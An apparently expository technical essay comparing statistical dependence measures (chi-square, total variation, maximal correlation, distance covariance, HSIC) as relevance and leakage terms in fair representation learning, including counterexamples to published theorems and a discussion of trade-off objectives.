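The kernel version meets the requirements with any characteristic kernel, but two such kernels can rank insufficient representations differently. In *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues proposed a measure whose true value doesn't depend on the kernel.

HSIC uses a kernel on each variable, which amounts to choosing a collection of functions of U and a collection of functions of W. It is the sum of squared covariances between suitable functions from the two collections. Its value depends on the kernels because they give some functions more weight than others. Fukumizu and colleagues divide out the variances first, so they sum squared correlations instead. They prove that this sum equals chi-square information for sufficiently rich kernels, including the Gaussian. The normalised measure therefore meets all three requirements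 whenever chi-square information is finite.

This holds for the population value. With a finite sample, some functions have almost no variance, and dividing by that variance would magnify noise. Fukumizu and colleagues add a small constant ε before dividing, and the estimate approaches chi-square information only if ε shrinks slowly as the sample grows. At any fixed ε, the estimate still depends on the kernel and on the scale of the representation, so the guarantees hold only approximately for a network trained on it.

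The normalisation did help detect weak dependence. Fukumizu and colleagues drew 100 data sets of 200 points from two independent variables, one of them split between two separate intervals, and rotated the points, which makes the variables dependent but leaves them uncorrelated. After a rotation of 4.5 degrees, a test based on the normalised measure, with a kernel width chosen by their own method, missed the dependence in 11 of the 100 data sets. HSIC, with its kernel width chosen the same way, missed it in 44, and three versions of a mutual information estimate missed it in 43 to 62.

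### Directed rank measures

For a numerical W, *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, by Azadkia and Chatterjee, averages the variance measure over thresholds, as mentioned earlier. The full coefficient draws the thresholds from the distribution of W itself and divides by the largest value that the average can take:

T = ∫ Var(P(W ≥ t | U)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{W ≥ t}) dμ(t).

Here μ is the distribution of W, and 1{W ≥ t} is 1 if W is at least t and 0 otherwise. The denominator depends only on W and equals 1/6 when W is continuous. In the general construction, D is the average squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. T is a weighted average, over thresholds, of the share of variance that U explains. For a yes-or-no W, T is again chi-square information.

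T meets all three requirements for any distributions, provided W is not constant. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 exactly when W is a function of U, which covers the noiseless targets on which f-divergences fail. It is "directed" because exchanging U and W changes its value. Only the order of W's values matters, so predicting income and predicting its logarithm give the same result. For an unordered variable such as ethnicity, one has to number the categories. The requirements hold for any numbering, but the value of T can depend on it.

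Azadkia and Chatterjee use the equality requirement to choose columns. Their algorithm, FOCI, starts with the column that has the highest estimated T with the target. It then keeps adding the column that contributes most given those already chosen, and stops when the best estimated contribution is zero or negative. A true contribution of zero means the target is independent of the new column given the chosen ones. But FOCI evaluates one column at a time, so it can miss columns that are informative only together. Suppose the target Y indicates whether two fair coins match. Each coin alone is independent of Y, so neither has any true contribution at the start, although the two together determine Y. A learned representation can combine the coins before anyone measures its relevance.

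A target or sensitive variable may also have several components, such as age and income together. Replacing "W ≥ t" with "every component of W is at least the corresponding component of t", which seems the natural extension, can miss dependence. *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (Huang, Li and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which W has two components and always lies in the triangle where both are at most 1 and their sum is at least 1. U affects only where W falls along the triangle's sloping edge. For any threshold t in the triangle, the region above and to the right of t meets that edge in at most one point, which has probability zero. Every threshold probability is therefore the same for all U, and the coefficient is zero despite the dependence.

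The remedy draws each component of the threshold independently, so some thresholds fall outside the triangle and cut off a whole stretch of the edge. It can be proved that the corrected coefficient is zero only at independence, and that adding variables to U leaves it unchanged exactly when W is independent of them given U.

Not every directed measure meets the full equality requirement. *A new coefficient of separation* (2025) lists a data processing inequality and a "conditional independence property" for its coefficient. TheLATTER property means that adding variables that carry no new information leaves the coefficient unchanged. This is only the half of the equality requirement that follows from the data processing inequality.

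Measures that meet the requirements can still rank insufficient representations differently, and Ansari and Fuchs describe when they must agree. They define an order on pairs of variables, the conditional convex order, and prove that a broad class of dependence measures preserves it. For a yes-or-no target, one representation ranks at or above another if the average of every convex function of its score is at least as large. A representation always ranks at or above any function of itself. But many pairs can't be ranked, including the questions "is the count 0?" and "is the count 2?", because their scores have the same variance but different distributions. This is why mutual information could rank the first question higher and accuracy the second.

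### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is an f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which is convex but consists of two straight lines. For a yes-or-no W, V is the mean absolute deviation of the score from the overall rate. V meets the independence and monotonicity requirements but not the equality requirement.

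Take four equally likely inputs for which P(W = 1) is 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The overall rate is 0.5, so the absolute deviations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.3. Merging the first two inputs gives both a score of 0.8 and a deviation of 0.3, and the mean stays at 0.3. Every strictly convex measure falls:

| Measure | Four inputs | First two merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation (total variation) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
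| Mutual information, in bits | 0.301 | 0.278 |
| Chi-square information | 0.380 | 0.360 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Kernel version, counting matches | 0.190 | 0.180 |

Merging inputs leaves the mean absolute deviation unchanged as long as no merged group contains scores on both sides of the overall rate. A network that maximises total variation with a yes-or-no target can therefore always reach the maximum by keeping only whether the score is above the overall rate and discarding everything else about it. In the invented population, relevance is 0.15 whether the network keeps the full count, only whether the count is 0, or only whether it is 2.

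Measures based on optimal transport have the same weakness. They define D as the lowest transport cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between values. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the resulting measures are monotone, are zero only at independence and reach their maximum only when W is a function of U. But if W has only two values, the optimal plan moves |p − q| of probability from one value to the other, where p and q are the two rates. If the transport cost is the same in both directions, the measure is then total variation multiplied by a constant. So a measure can reach its maximum only when W is a function of U and still fail the equality requirement.

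Rank measures can have the same problem. Strothmann and colleagues discuss a coefficient that replaces the squared differences in T with absolute ones. Merging two values of U leaves this coefficient unchanged if both values shift W upwards compared with the population, so that W's cumulative distribution function given either value lies below the overall one.

For leakage, where the equality requirement isn't needed, total variation (V) is attractive because its value has a direct meaning. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of gender from R(X) is correct with probability ½ + V, whereas the variance measure gave only an upper limit. 2V is also the largest difference in selection rates between men and women that any later yes-or-no rule can produce from R(X). For the count, V is 0.15, so the largest difference is 30 percentage points, which results from selecting everyone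 with a count of 2. The drawback is that, for two continuous variables, Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux know of no estimator whose error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n.

### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation, the largest correlation between any function of U and any function of W, is not an average over U, and Borgonovo and colleagues place it outside their framework. It is closely related to such averages, though. *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) starts from a fixed function g(W) and asks how well a function of U can correlate with it. The highest possible squared correlation is

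Var(E[g(W) | U]) / Var(g(W)).

For each g, this ratio fits the general construction, with a D that is convex but compares only the averages of g. Squared maximal correlation is the largest of these ratios over all g. R can't increase any of the ratios, so it can't increase the largest, which makes maximal correlation monotone. Maximal correlation is also zero only when the variables are independent, because g can be the indicator of any event.

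The equality requirement also holds when W is a yes-or-no variable. Every non-constant function of W is then W multiplied by one number and shifted by another, which doesn't affect the ratio. Squared maximal correlation therefore equals Var(P(W = 1 | U))/Var(W), which is chi-square information. In the table above, merging the first two inputs lowers maximal correlation from about 0.616 to 0.600.

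With more values, it can fail. Let U consist of two independent fair coins, U₁ and U₂. Let W₁ agree with U₁ 90% of the time and W₂ agree with U₂ 70% of the time, with independent errors, and let W be the pair (W₁,W₂). The correlation is 0.8 between U₁ and W₁ and 0.4 between U₂ and W₂. The maximal correlation between U and W is the larger of these, 0.8. If R(U) keeps U₁ and discards U₂, the maximal correlation between R(U) and W is still 0.8, even though R(U) carries no information about W₂. Mutual information falls from 0.650 to 0.531 bits, and chi-square information falls from 0.902 to 0.640.

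A matrix makes the relation between the two measures clear. When U and W have finitely many values, let

Q(u,w) = P(u,w) / √(P(u)P(w)).

The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions. The second largest is the maximal correlation. Chi-square information is the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the first. In the example, the singular values are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.32, so chi-square information is 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.32² = 0.9024. Chi-square information includes every correlated pair of functions, whereas maximal correlation includes only the strongest. If either variable has only two values, there is just one singular value after the first, and chi-square information is the square of maximal correlation.

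The pair of functions with the highest correlation may also concern very few people. Suppose U and W each exceed some threshold for 1% of the population, always for the same people, and are otherwise independent. The two indicator functions are identical, so the maximal correlation is 1, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux object to maximal correlation because it often takes its highest value without any obvious strong dependence. If it were used to measure relevance, a representation that retained only that 1% event would get the highest possible score.

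Maximal correlation limits the leakage through each function separately, because no function of R(X) can have a higher correlation with any function of A. If it is zero, R(X) and A are independent. Above zero, however, it depends only on the strongest link between them. If W₁ and W₂ in the example were two sensitive variables, a small reduction in the leakage about W₂ wouldn't lower the measure until the leakage about W₁ had fallen to the same level.

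### Use in fairness training

Researchers have mostly applied these measures to a model's predictions instead of to a separate representation, adding the dependence between the prediction and A to the training loss as a penalty. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) trace the development of this approach in *Dr. FERMI*. Early work penalised covariance. In 2019, Mary and others, Grari and others, and Baharlouei and others turned to maximal correlation. In 2022, Lowy and others used exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) in a method named FERMI. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn define ERMI as the sum of all the squared singular values of Q. This equals chi-square information plus 1, and the constant does not affect training.

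They give two reasons for preferring ERMI to maximal correlation. The first is that ERMI is an upper bound on several other measures of unfairness, so making it small makes them small too. For maximal correlation, the bound follows from the matrix, because the sum of the squares can't be less than the largest of them. The second is that large models train on small batches of data, and Baharlouei and Razaviyayn report that ERMI has a batch algorithm with a proof of convergence, while mutual information and maximal correlation do not. In the most common experiments, A is a yes-or-no variable, and ERMI and squared maximal correlation are then the same quantity. The choice between them begins to affect what is penalised when both A and the prediction have at least three values.

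A model with a low penalty on its training data may be unfair on a different population, as happens with income predictors trained in one US state and used in another. Dr. FERMI therefore penalises the largest value of ERMI over all matrices close to the training data's matrix Q.

In *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023) consider maximal correlation infeasible to compute for representations with many dimensions. Their alternative measures the mutual information between a few weighted sums of each variable's components, with the weights chosen to make it as high as possible. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent. When they used it as the leakage term in an existing method for fair representations, it gave fairer results than the method's own correlation-based term.

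It isn't monotone, though. Let U be a pair of independent standard normal variables, let W be U₁² + U₂² plus a little noise, and let the measure use one weighted sum of each variable's components. Any weighted sum of U₁ and U₂ reveals only part of the squared length U₁² + U₂². The squared length is a single number that contains all the information U has about W, so replacing U with it raises the measure. The measure's value for a representation is therefore an upper bound on the value later users can reach by applying linear functions to the representation, but not on the value they can reach by applying a neural network.

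## Distance covariance and HSIC: where the requirements fail

Of the three requirements, distance covariance meets only the independence requirement. The same is true of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the family to which it belongs. Huang and colleagues name mutual information as one measure that meets all three, but they train their network with distance covariance, which is easier to compute, and present it as having the same properties. Zhou and colleagues also present it this way when they use it for both relevance and leakage.

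### How distance covariance works

Draw three people independently from the population and write their values as (U,W), (U′,W′) and (U″,W″). In its squared form, distance covariance is

dCov[U,W] = E|U − U′||W − W′| + E|U − U′| E|W − W′| − 2E|U − U′||W − W″|.

If U or W has several components, the bars stand for straight-line distance. When U and W are independent, all three expectations of products equal E|U − U′| E|W − W′|, so the terms cancel.

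In the earlier example, U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and W = U². The three terms are 36/81, 32/81 and −60/81, so the distance covariance is 8/81, or about 0.1, although the correlation is zero.

For a one-number U and a yes-or-no W, the definition reduces to a simpler formula. Let p = P(W = 1), and let F₁(r) and F₀(r) be the shares of people with W = 1 and W = 0 whose U is at most r. Then

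dCov[U,W] = 4p²(1 − p)² ∫ (F₁(r) − F₀(r))² dr.

The integral runs over the scale on which U is recorded, so the result depends on the units of U.

### Why zero means independence

The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of U is φ_U(s) = E[exp(isU)], where i is the imaginary unit, and it determines the distribution of U completely. U and W are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function is the product φ_U(s)φ_W(t). For one-number variables, distance covariance equals

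(1/π²) ∫∫ |φ_{U,W}(s,t) − φ_U(s)φ_W(t)|² / (s²t²) ds dt,

and a similar formula holds in higher dimensions. The integrand is never negative. If the variables are dependent, the two functions differ at some point, and by continuity they differ in a whole region around it, which makes the integral positive. Edelmann, Terzer and Richards (2022), in *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance*, give this argument in full. They also show that the value is finite whenever U and W have finite average size.

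The property helps detect nonlinear relationships in practice. Edelmann and colleagues tested three pairs of genes for dependence, using expression levels from 295 breast cancer samples. Tests based on distance covariance gave p-values of 0.00001, 0.00001 and 0.0003, while those based on ordinary covariance gave 0.079, 0.503 and 0.930.

Janson (2019), in *On Distance Covariance in Metric and Hilbert Spaces*, proves that the independence property holds when the distances are raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2. At 2, the formula for scalar variables reduces to four times the squared covariance, which is zero for U and U² in the example above.

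### HSIC

HSIC has the same form, with similarities in place of distances. For a kernel k on U and a kernel l on W,

HSIC[U,W] = E[k(U,U′)l(W,W′)] + E[k(U,U′)] E[l(W,W′)] − 2E[k(U,U′)l(W,W″)].

HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, provided both kernels are characteristic, as Gaussian kernels are. Distance covariance is four times the HSIC computed with the kernel k(u,u′) = ½(|u| + |u′| − |u − u′|) and the same choice of kernel for W. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, credit Sejdinovic and others with proving this equivalence in 2013.

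HSIC uses a kernel on U as well as on W, whereas the earlier kernel measure used one only on W. HSIC therefore also compares people whose values of U are similar but not identical. This makes it easy to estimate from a sample, because two people in a sample rarely have exactly the same representation, but it also makes the value depend on how the representation is arranged in space.

### Monotonicity fails

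Multiplying U by a number t multiplies every distance |U − U′| by |t|, so

dCov[tU,W] = |t| dCov[U,W].

Doubling U doubles dCov[U,W]. This violates monotonicity, which requires dCov[2U,W] ≤ dCov[U,W] because 2U is a function of U. A network could therefore raise its measured relevance without limit by scaling its outputs up, or bring its measured leakage close to zero by scaling them down, without changing the information they contain. Yang and Xu (2023), in *Functional sufficient dimension reduction through distance covariance*, impose a fixed scale for this reason.

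Fixing the scale is not enough. These are the distance covariances for the invented population of 200 people, with each column coded as 0 or 1:

| Representation | Relevance to income | Leakage about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Count of "yes" entries | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Long hours only | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Degree only | 0.0225 | 0 |

Dropping the degree column raises the measured leakage from 0.064 to 0.09. It should not rise, because someone with both columns can ignore the degree and guess gender at least as well as someone with only the other column. Relevance should be equal for the count and the pair of columns, since both are sufficient for income, but the count scores higher. The variance measure gives the pair a relevance of 0.045 and a leakage of 0.09, and agrees with distance covariance in the other three rows.

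The degree is independent of long hours and gender together. Including it in the representation adds to the distances between people in a way unrelated to gender, which dilutes the pattern long hours create.

In Janson's general example of this effect, two pairs of variables share their first component, and their second components are independent of everything else. Dropping the second components raises the distance covariance because, in the formula with characteristic functions, they multiply the difference inside the integral by factors with absolute value at most 1. For instance, if X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, the distance covariance is 0.292 between (X₁,X₂) and X₁, and 0.401 between X₁ and itself.

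A Gaussian kernel doesn't solve either problem. Suppose the representation is the long-hours column, its kernel has width σ = 1, and the kernel on gender is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. HSIC is then 0.035 if the column contains 0 and 1, 0.09 if it contains 0 and 10, and 0.00045 if it contains 0 and 0.1. For a continuous representation, HSIC approaches zero if the network shrinks its outputs, because the kernel value for every pair of people approaches 1. It also approaches zero if the network stretches them far enough, because the kernel value for any two different people approaches 0.

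Adding irrelevant components to a representation lowers Gaussian HSIC even more than distance covariance. With σ = 1, each independent standard normal component multiplies HSIC by exactly 1/√3, so ten of them divide it by 243. By comparison, adding ten such components to X₁ lowers the distance covariance between the representation and X₁ from 0.401 to about 0.12. A later user can delete the added components and restore the original HSIC.

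### Does a standard normal representation repair this?

Huang et al. and Zhou et al. require the representation R(X) to have a standard normal distribution, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1. Since the best representation is never unique, they pick one with a simple distribution. The constraint also rules out rescaling and fixes the number of components.

But monotonicity still fails. Let X be a standard normal variable, and let Y = 1 when |X| is above 0.6745, which happens for half the population. Compare two representations:

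- R₁ = X.
- R₂ = Φ⁻¹(2Φ(|X|) − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The expression 2Φ(|X|) − 1 is a person's rank by |X|, from 0 to 1. These ranks are uniformly distributed, so Φ⁻¹ turns them into a standard normal variable. Both representations therefore have the required distribution. R₂ is a function of R₁, and each determines Y, since Y = 1 exactly when |R₁| is above 0.6745 or, equivalently, when R₂ is above 0.

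Any measure that meets the three requirements gives R₁ and R₂ the same relevance. Their distance covariances with Y are

dCov[R₁,Y] ≈ 0.071 and dCov[R₂,Y] = √(2/π) − 1/√π ≈ 0.234.

The cumulative curves F₁ and F₀ explain the gap. Under R₁, the people with Y = 1 lie in both tails and those with Y = 0 lie in the middle, so the curves cross at zero and are never more than 0.5 apart. Under R₂, the two groups lie on opposite sides of zero, so the curves are 1 apart at zero.

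Distance correlation doesn't help either. It removes the effect of scale by dividing dCov[U,W] by √(dCov[U,U] dCov[W,W]) and taking the square root. But R₁ and R₂ have the same distribution, so the divisor is the same for both, and their distance correlations with Y still differ, at 0.47 and 0.86.

### The gap in the proof

The example contradicts Theorem 3.2 in the 2021 version of the paper by Huang and colleagues. The theorem is that every sufficient, standard normal representation minimises their training loss among all standard normal representations. Within that class, minimising the loss means maximising dCov[R(X),Y]. R₁ is sufficient and standard normal, but R₂ has more than three times its distance covariance with Y.

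The proof treats the one-dimensional case. It takes any other standard normal representation R, writes ρ for its correlation with R*, and splits it into two parts:

R = ρR* + ε, where ε = R − ρR*.

The remainder ε is uncorrelated with R* by construction. The proof then asserts that ε is independent of R*, and that it is therefore independent of Y too. If that were true, the rest would follow. Adding independent noise to a variable can't raise its distance covariance with Y, by a theorem of Székely and Rizzo. Hence

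dCov[R,Y] ≤ dCov[ρR*,Y] = |ρ| dCov[R*,Y] ≤ dCov[R*,Y].

But uncorrelated variables needn't be independent, even if each is normal. With R* = R₁ and R = R₂, the correlation ρ is zero because R₂ takes the same value at X and −X. The remainder ε is then R₂, which is a function of R₁ and determines Y. The argument would imply dCov[R₂,Y] ≤ 0, but the true value is 0.234.

Zhou and colleagues, who build on the 2024 journal version of this work, state a similar theorem for the case where Y and A are independent. If the theorem means that every standard normal representation that is sufficient for Y and independent of A minimises their loss, the same example refutes it. When A is a coin toss independent of X and Y, both R₁ and R₂ have zero leakage, but R₂ has the lower loss.

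### What the constraint does secure

Someone training a network mostly needs the converse of Theorem 3.2, that every maximiser is sufficient. The constraint guarantees this in some cases.

Suppose P(Y | X) takes only finitely many forms, so people fall into finitely many types. Suppose X also varies continuously within each type, so R can spread the people of one type over any range of values. If a standard normal R is not sufficient, then at least two types, i and j, occur together over some range of R. We can replace some people of type i with people of type j in the lower part of this range, and do the opposite in the upper part. R stays standard normal if we add as many people as we remove at every value of R.

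Distance covariance is the squared length of a vector representing the difference between the joint distribution of R and Y and the product of their marginals. The exchange adds some nonzero vector v to this vector, and the reverse exchange subtracts v. The average squared length after the two exchanges is the original value plus ‖v‖², so at least one of them increases the distance covariance. An insufficient R therefore can't maximise it.

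In the earlier example, this means that maximising dCov[R(X),Y] can't discard information about Y, although it rejects R₁, which loses nothing.

The guarantee fails when there are infinitely many types. Let X = Y be the time of day, uniformly distributed and recorded as a point on a 24-hour clock face. Let one representation be the time since midnight and another the time to the nearest midnight, each transformed to have a standard normal distribution. The second has the same value at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so it isn't sufficient.

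Yet the two representations have the same distance covariance with Y. When R is a single number, dCov[R,Y] is an integral over thresholds r, and the contribution at each threshold depends only on which people have R ≤ r. Here those people always occupy a single arc of the clock. At each threshold, the arcs for the two representations have the same length, so they differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect distances. A classical rearrangement inequality shows that no other set of the same size contributes more than an arc. Both representations therefore maximise distance covariance with Y, although one of them is insufficient.

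### Linear maps of normal inputs

The proof by Huang and colleagues does work when R and R* are jointly normal, because uncorrelated variables are then independent. Suppose that X is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and that Y depends on X only through one weighted sum η·X, where η has length 1. Let the representation be another such sum, β·X, and let θ be the angle between β and η. Then β·X is cos θ times η·X plus noise that is independent of both η·X and Y, so

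dCov[β·X,Y] ≤ |cos θ| dCov[η·X,Y].

Unless Y is independent of X, the maximisers are exactly η and −η, and both give sufficient representations.

Sheng and Yin used distance covariance for linear reduction in 2016, and Yang and Xu extended their propositions to inputs that are whole curves, such as the absorbance spectrum of a piece of meat. They don't require normality, but they assume that the part of the input that matters for Y is independent of the rest. They note that this holds for normal inputs and approximately for many high-dimensional ones.

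When more than one direction is relevant, dropping a direction from a minimal sufficient set can raise the distance covariance, contrary to Yang and Xu's Proposition 2.1, which states that it always falls. Let Y = X₁ + δX₂², where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and δ is a small positive number. Both directions are necessary for sufficiency. But as δ shrinks, the distance covariance with Y approaches 0.292 for the pair and 0.401 for X₁ alone, as in the earlier example, so dropping X₂ raises the distance covariance when δ is small enough. The proof of the proposition relies on a lemma that rules this out, but Janson's example contradicts that lemma.

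Zhou and colleagues use the linear result to illustrate how their method removes a sensitive variable. In the simplest version of their example, Y depends on one weighted sum of normal inputs and A on another, each with independent noise. The best linear representation with zero leakage is the sum for Y minus its projection onto the sum for A. This is correct for single directions, by the same argument as above.

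### Small leakage is not a ceiling

Distance covariance, and HSIC with characteristic kernels, meet the independence requirement, so a leakage of exactly zero still guarantees that R(X) is independent of A.

Above zero, the guarantee disappears, even for a standard normal representation. Let R(X) = X be standard normal, divide the number line into intervals of length 0.1, and let A alternate between 0 and 1 from one interval to the next. R(X) determines A completely, but

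dCov[R(X),A] ≈ 0.1²/(24√π) ≈ 0.00024.

A later user who knows the pattern can move everyone with A = 0 below zero and everyone with A = 1 above it while keeping the distribution standard normal. This raises the distance covariance almost a thousandfold, to 0.234. Shorter intervals can bring the original distance covariance arbitrarily close to zero, and the later user can still recover A every time.

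Continuity and monotonicity conflict here as they did with the exchanged decimal digits. Janson proves that distance covariance changes continuously with the joint distribution, provided the average sizes of the variables also converge. A fine enough pattern is close to independence in this sense, so its distance covariance must be small. The same continuity makes a simple estimate from samples possible.

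A small value does limit later users whose predictions change slowly with R. For a one-number R and a yes-or-no A, the two groups' averages of a smooth score h(R) differ by at most

√dCov[R,A] / (2p(1 − p)) × √(∫ h′(r)² dr),

where p = P(A = 1). This follows from the formula with F₁ and F₀ and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example with alternating intervals, suppose a bank's credit score rises steadily from 0 to 1 while R rises by one unit, and is flat elsewhere. The group averages then differ by at most 3.1 percentage points. But a score that rises and falls with every interval has a very large ∫ h′(r)² dr, so the bound no longer excludes anything. The person who trains the representation would need to know how smooth every later predictor will be.

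### Why use them all the same

Huang and colleagues chose distance covariance because mutual information requires estimating the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginal densities, which is difficult in many dimensions. Distance covariance requires only the distances between pairs of people in the sample, with no kernel width and no second network to estimate the dependence during training. It also works unchanged when the target or sensitive variable has several components. Edelmann and colleagues give an unbiased estimator that averages over all groups of four people, and a rearranged version whose computation time grows only with the square of the sample size.

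Sensitivity to geometry can also be useful for relevance. R₁ and R₂ contain the same information about Y, but a later user needs only one threshold to extract it from R₂ and two from R₁, so a linear model can use R₂ but not R₁. Distance covariance gives R₂ a higher score, while a measure that meets all three requirements scores them equally. In the invented population, distance covariance also gives the count a higher score than both columns, and the count leaks less about gender.

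Huang and colleagues tested their representations by fitting linear models to them. In one simulation with 10,000 points, Y depended on two of the 20 inputs, plus a little noise. The prediction error was 0.127 with their representation, compared with 0.147 for a network trained directly to minimise squared error and 1.48 for Li's sliced inverse regression. With more noise, their error was 0.555, slightly worse than the 0.549 of another method based on distance correlation.

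For leakage, the same preference is a weakness. Information about the target is more useful when it is easy to extract, but someone trying to recover A may be willing to use a complicated predictor. A penalty on distance covariance puts the least pressure on the network to remove the patterns that only such a predictor can find.

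## Combining the two aims in one objective

Training a network means improving a single number, so relevance and leakage have to enter the same objective. There are three common forms:

- Hard limit: maximise V[R(X),Y] among the representations with V[R(X),A] ≤ ε.
- Penalty: maximise V[R(X),Y] − c·V[R(X),A], for some c > 0.
- Convex combination: maximise αV[R(X),Y] − (1 − α)V[R(X),A], for some α between 0 and 1.

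The second and third objectives are equivalent, since dividing the third by α gives the second with c = (1 − α)/α. For example, α = 0.5 corresponds to c = 1, and α = 0.1 to c = 9.

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight. With total variation as the leakage measure and equal numbers of men and women, ε = 0.05 means that nobody can guess gender from R(X) correctly more than 55% of the time. A weight has no such interpretation, and with distance covariance its effect depends on the units of the data. If A is age, recording it in years instead of decades multiplies the leakage by 10, so α = 0.5 with years is equivalent to α = 1/11 with decades.

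### Points that a weighted sum misses

Every maximiser of a weighted sum also solves a hard-limit problem, the one whose limit equals its own leakage. If another representation had more relevance and no more leakage, its weighted sum would be higher too. The converse fails, as three representations from the invented population show under the variance measure:

| Representation | Relevance | Leakage | Weighted sum |
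|---|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| "Is the count 2?" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 − 0.03c |
| Count of "yes" entries | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 − 0.045c |

With a limit of 0.03 on leakage, no function of the two columns has more relevance than "is the count 2?". But this function doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any weight c, because it beats the degree only if c is below 1/4 and the count only if c is above 1. As c rises past 1/2, the maximiser changes from the count directly to the degree. On a plot of relevance against leakage, "is the count 2?" lies below the straight line between the other two, and a point below such a line can't maximise a weighted sum.

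Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, suspect this is why their weighted objective did not cover the whole trade-off on census data from New York.

One remedy is to penalise only the leakage above the limit ε, by maximising V[R(X),Y] − c·max(0, V[R(X),A] − ε). With ε = 0.03 and any c above 1, this objective selects "is the count 2?".

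Another is to allow randomness. Starting from the count, we can move randomly chosen people out of the middle group, putting those with a degree in the top group and those with long hours in the bottom group. If a fraction k stays in the middle, the relevance is 0.045/(2 − k) and the leakage is 0.045k²/(2 − k). With k = 1/2 these are 0.03 and 0.0075, so this representation has the same relevance as "is the count 2?" and a quarter of the leakage. Within this family, the best k falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as c rises from 1/3, so a weighted sum reaches every point except zero leakage. Near k = 0, leakage grows with k² and relevance with k, so for any c, some small k above 0 gives a better weighted sum than k = 0.

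If dependence on the sensitive variable must be exactly zero, the problem may have no solution. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses canonical correlation analysis. This method takes two sets of measurements of the same people, such as MRI and PET scans, and finds weighted sums of each that correlate as strongly as possible. Hou and colleagues first require every function of these sums to be independent of the sensitive variable. The sums must also have a fixed variance, which excludes constants, so it may be impossible to meet both requirements. The paper therefore requires only zero covariance between the sums and the sensitive variable. This removes one direction from each set of measurements and leaves an ordinary canonical correlation problem with an exact solution, but a nonlinear predictor may still recover the sensitive variable.

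### Fair Sufficient Representation Learning

Zhou and colleagues start from a hard-limit problem, which is to maximise relevance subject to zero leakage and a standard normal R(X). They then turn both constraints into penalties and minimise

L(R) = −αV[R(X),Y] + (1 − α)V[R(X),A] + λD[R(X),Z].

V is distance covariance and Z is a standard normal vector with as many components as R(X). D is the energy distance,

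D[U,Z] = 2E|U − Z| − E|U − U′| − E|Z − Z′|,

where U′ and Z′ are independent copies of U and Z. It compares distances between the two distributions with distances inside each, and it is zero exactly when the distributions are the same.

Training has two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts R to lower the loss, which the program estimates from distances between records and from random draws of Z. In the second, R is fixed and a separate predictor learns Y from R(X), without using A, with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. For the *Adult* data, R is a linear map from 106 inputs to 8 numbers, and the predictor is a logistic regression. Training makes 60 passes over the data in batches of 128 records.

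In their first theorem, Zhou and colleagues assume that Y and A are independent. They state that if a standard normal representation R₀ is sufficient for Y and independent of A, it minimises the loss among all standard normal representations, for any α. The proof compares R₀ with any other standard normal R, term by term. The energy distance is zero for both. The leakage is zero for R₀ and can't be lower for R. For relevance, the proof relies on the theorem by Huang and colleagues, which fails for distance covariance. This last step would be sound with a measure that meets all three requirements.

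### Why a standard normal representation

One-to-one maps don't change a monotone measure, so relevance and leakage alone can't single out one representation. Huang and colleagues narrow the choice by also asking that the components be independent of one another, so that each describes something separate, and that the distribution stay the same after any rotation. By a theorem that goes back to Maxwell, only a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variances meets both conditions in two or more dimensions.

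The normalisation loses no information if R(X) has a probability density and finite variance, because by optimal transport theory there is then a one-to-one map from R(X) to a standard normal variable. No such map exists if the representation takes only finitely many values. For example, the count in the invented population takes three values, so no function of it is normally distributed.

Even an exactly normal representation isn't unique. Any rotation of it is also standard normal, and so are many other rearrangements. With a single component, for instance, one can exchange the lower and upper halves of the population while keeping the order within each half. A measure that meets the three requirements has the same value for all these versions. Distance covariance doesn't change under rotation, but it does change under the other rearrangements. It also changes with scale, so in this method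 the normal target also keeps R(X) from growing or shrinking.

Huang and colleagues make R(X) follow a normal distribution by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a second network, which learns to distinguish values of R(X) from normal draws. They use this network to move the values step by step towards the normal distribution, then train R to match the moved values while raising its distance covariance with Y. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison needs only encoded data and normal samples, not a formula for the density of R(X). Energy distance has the same advantage and doesn't need a second network.

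### What holds the scale in place

The energy term can control the scale only if λ is large enough. Suppose that R(X) is standard normal with 8 components, and multiply it by t. Both distance covariances are then multiplied by t. Let

g = αV[R(X),Y] − (1 − α)V[R(X),A].

Each component of tR(X) − Z has variance 1 + t², and similar sums give the other two distances in D. The loss is therefore

L(tR) = −gt + 2.74λ(2√(1 + t²) − √2·t − √2),

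where 2.74 is the average length of a standard normal vector in 8 dimensions. For large t, the energy term grows like 2.74(2 − √2)λt, or about 1.6λt. If g is greater than 1.6λ, the loss falls without bound as t increases. The best t for other values of g follows from setting the derivative to zero:

| g/λ | −3.9 or lower | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | above 1.6 |
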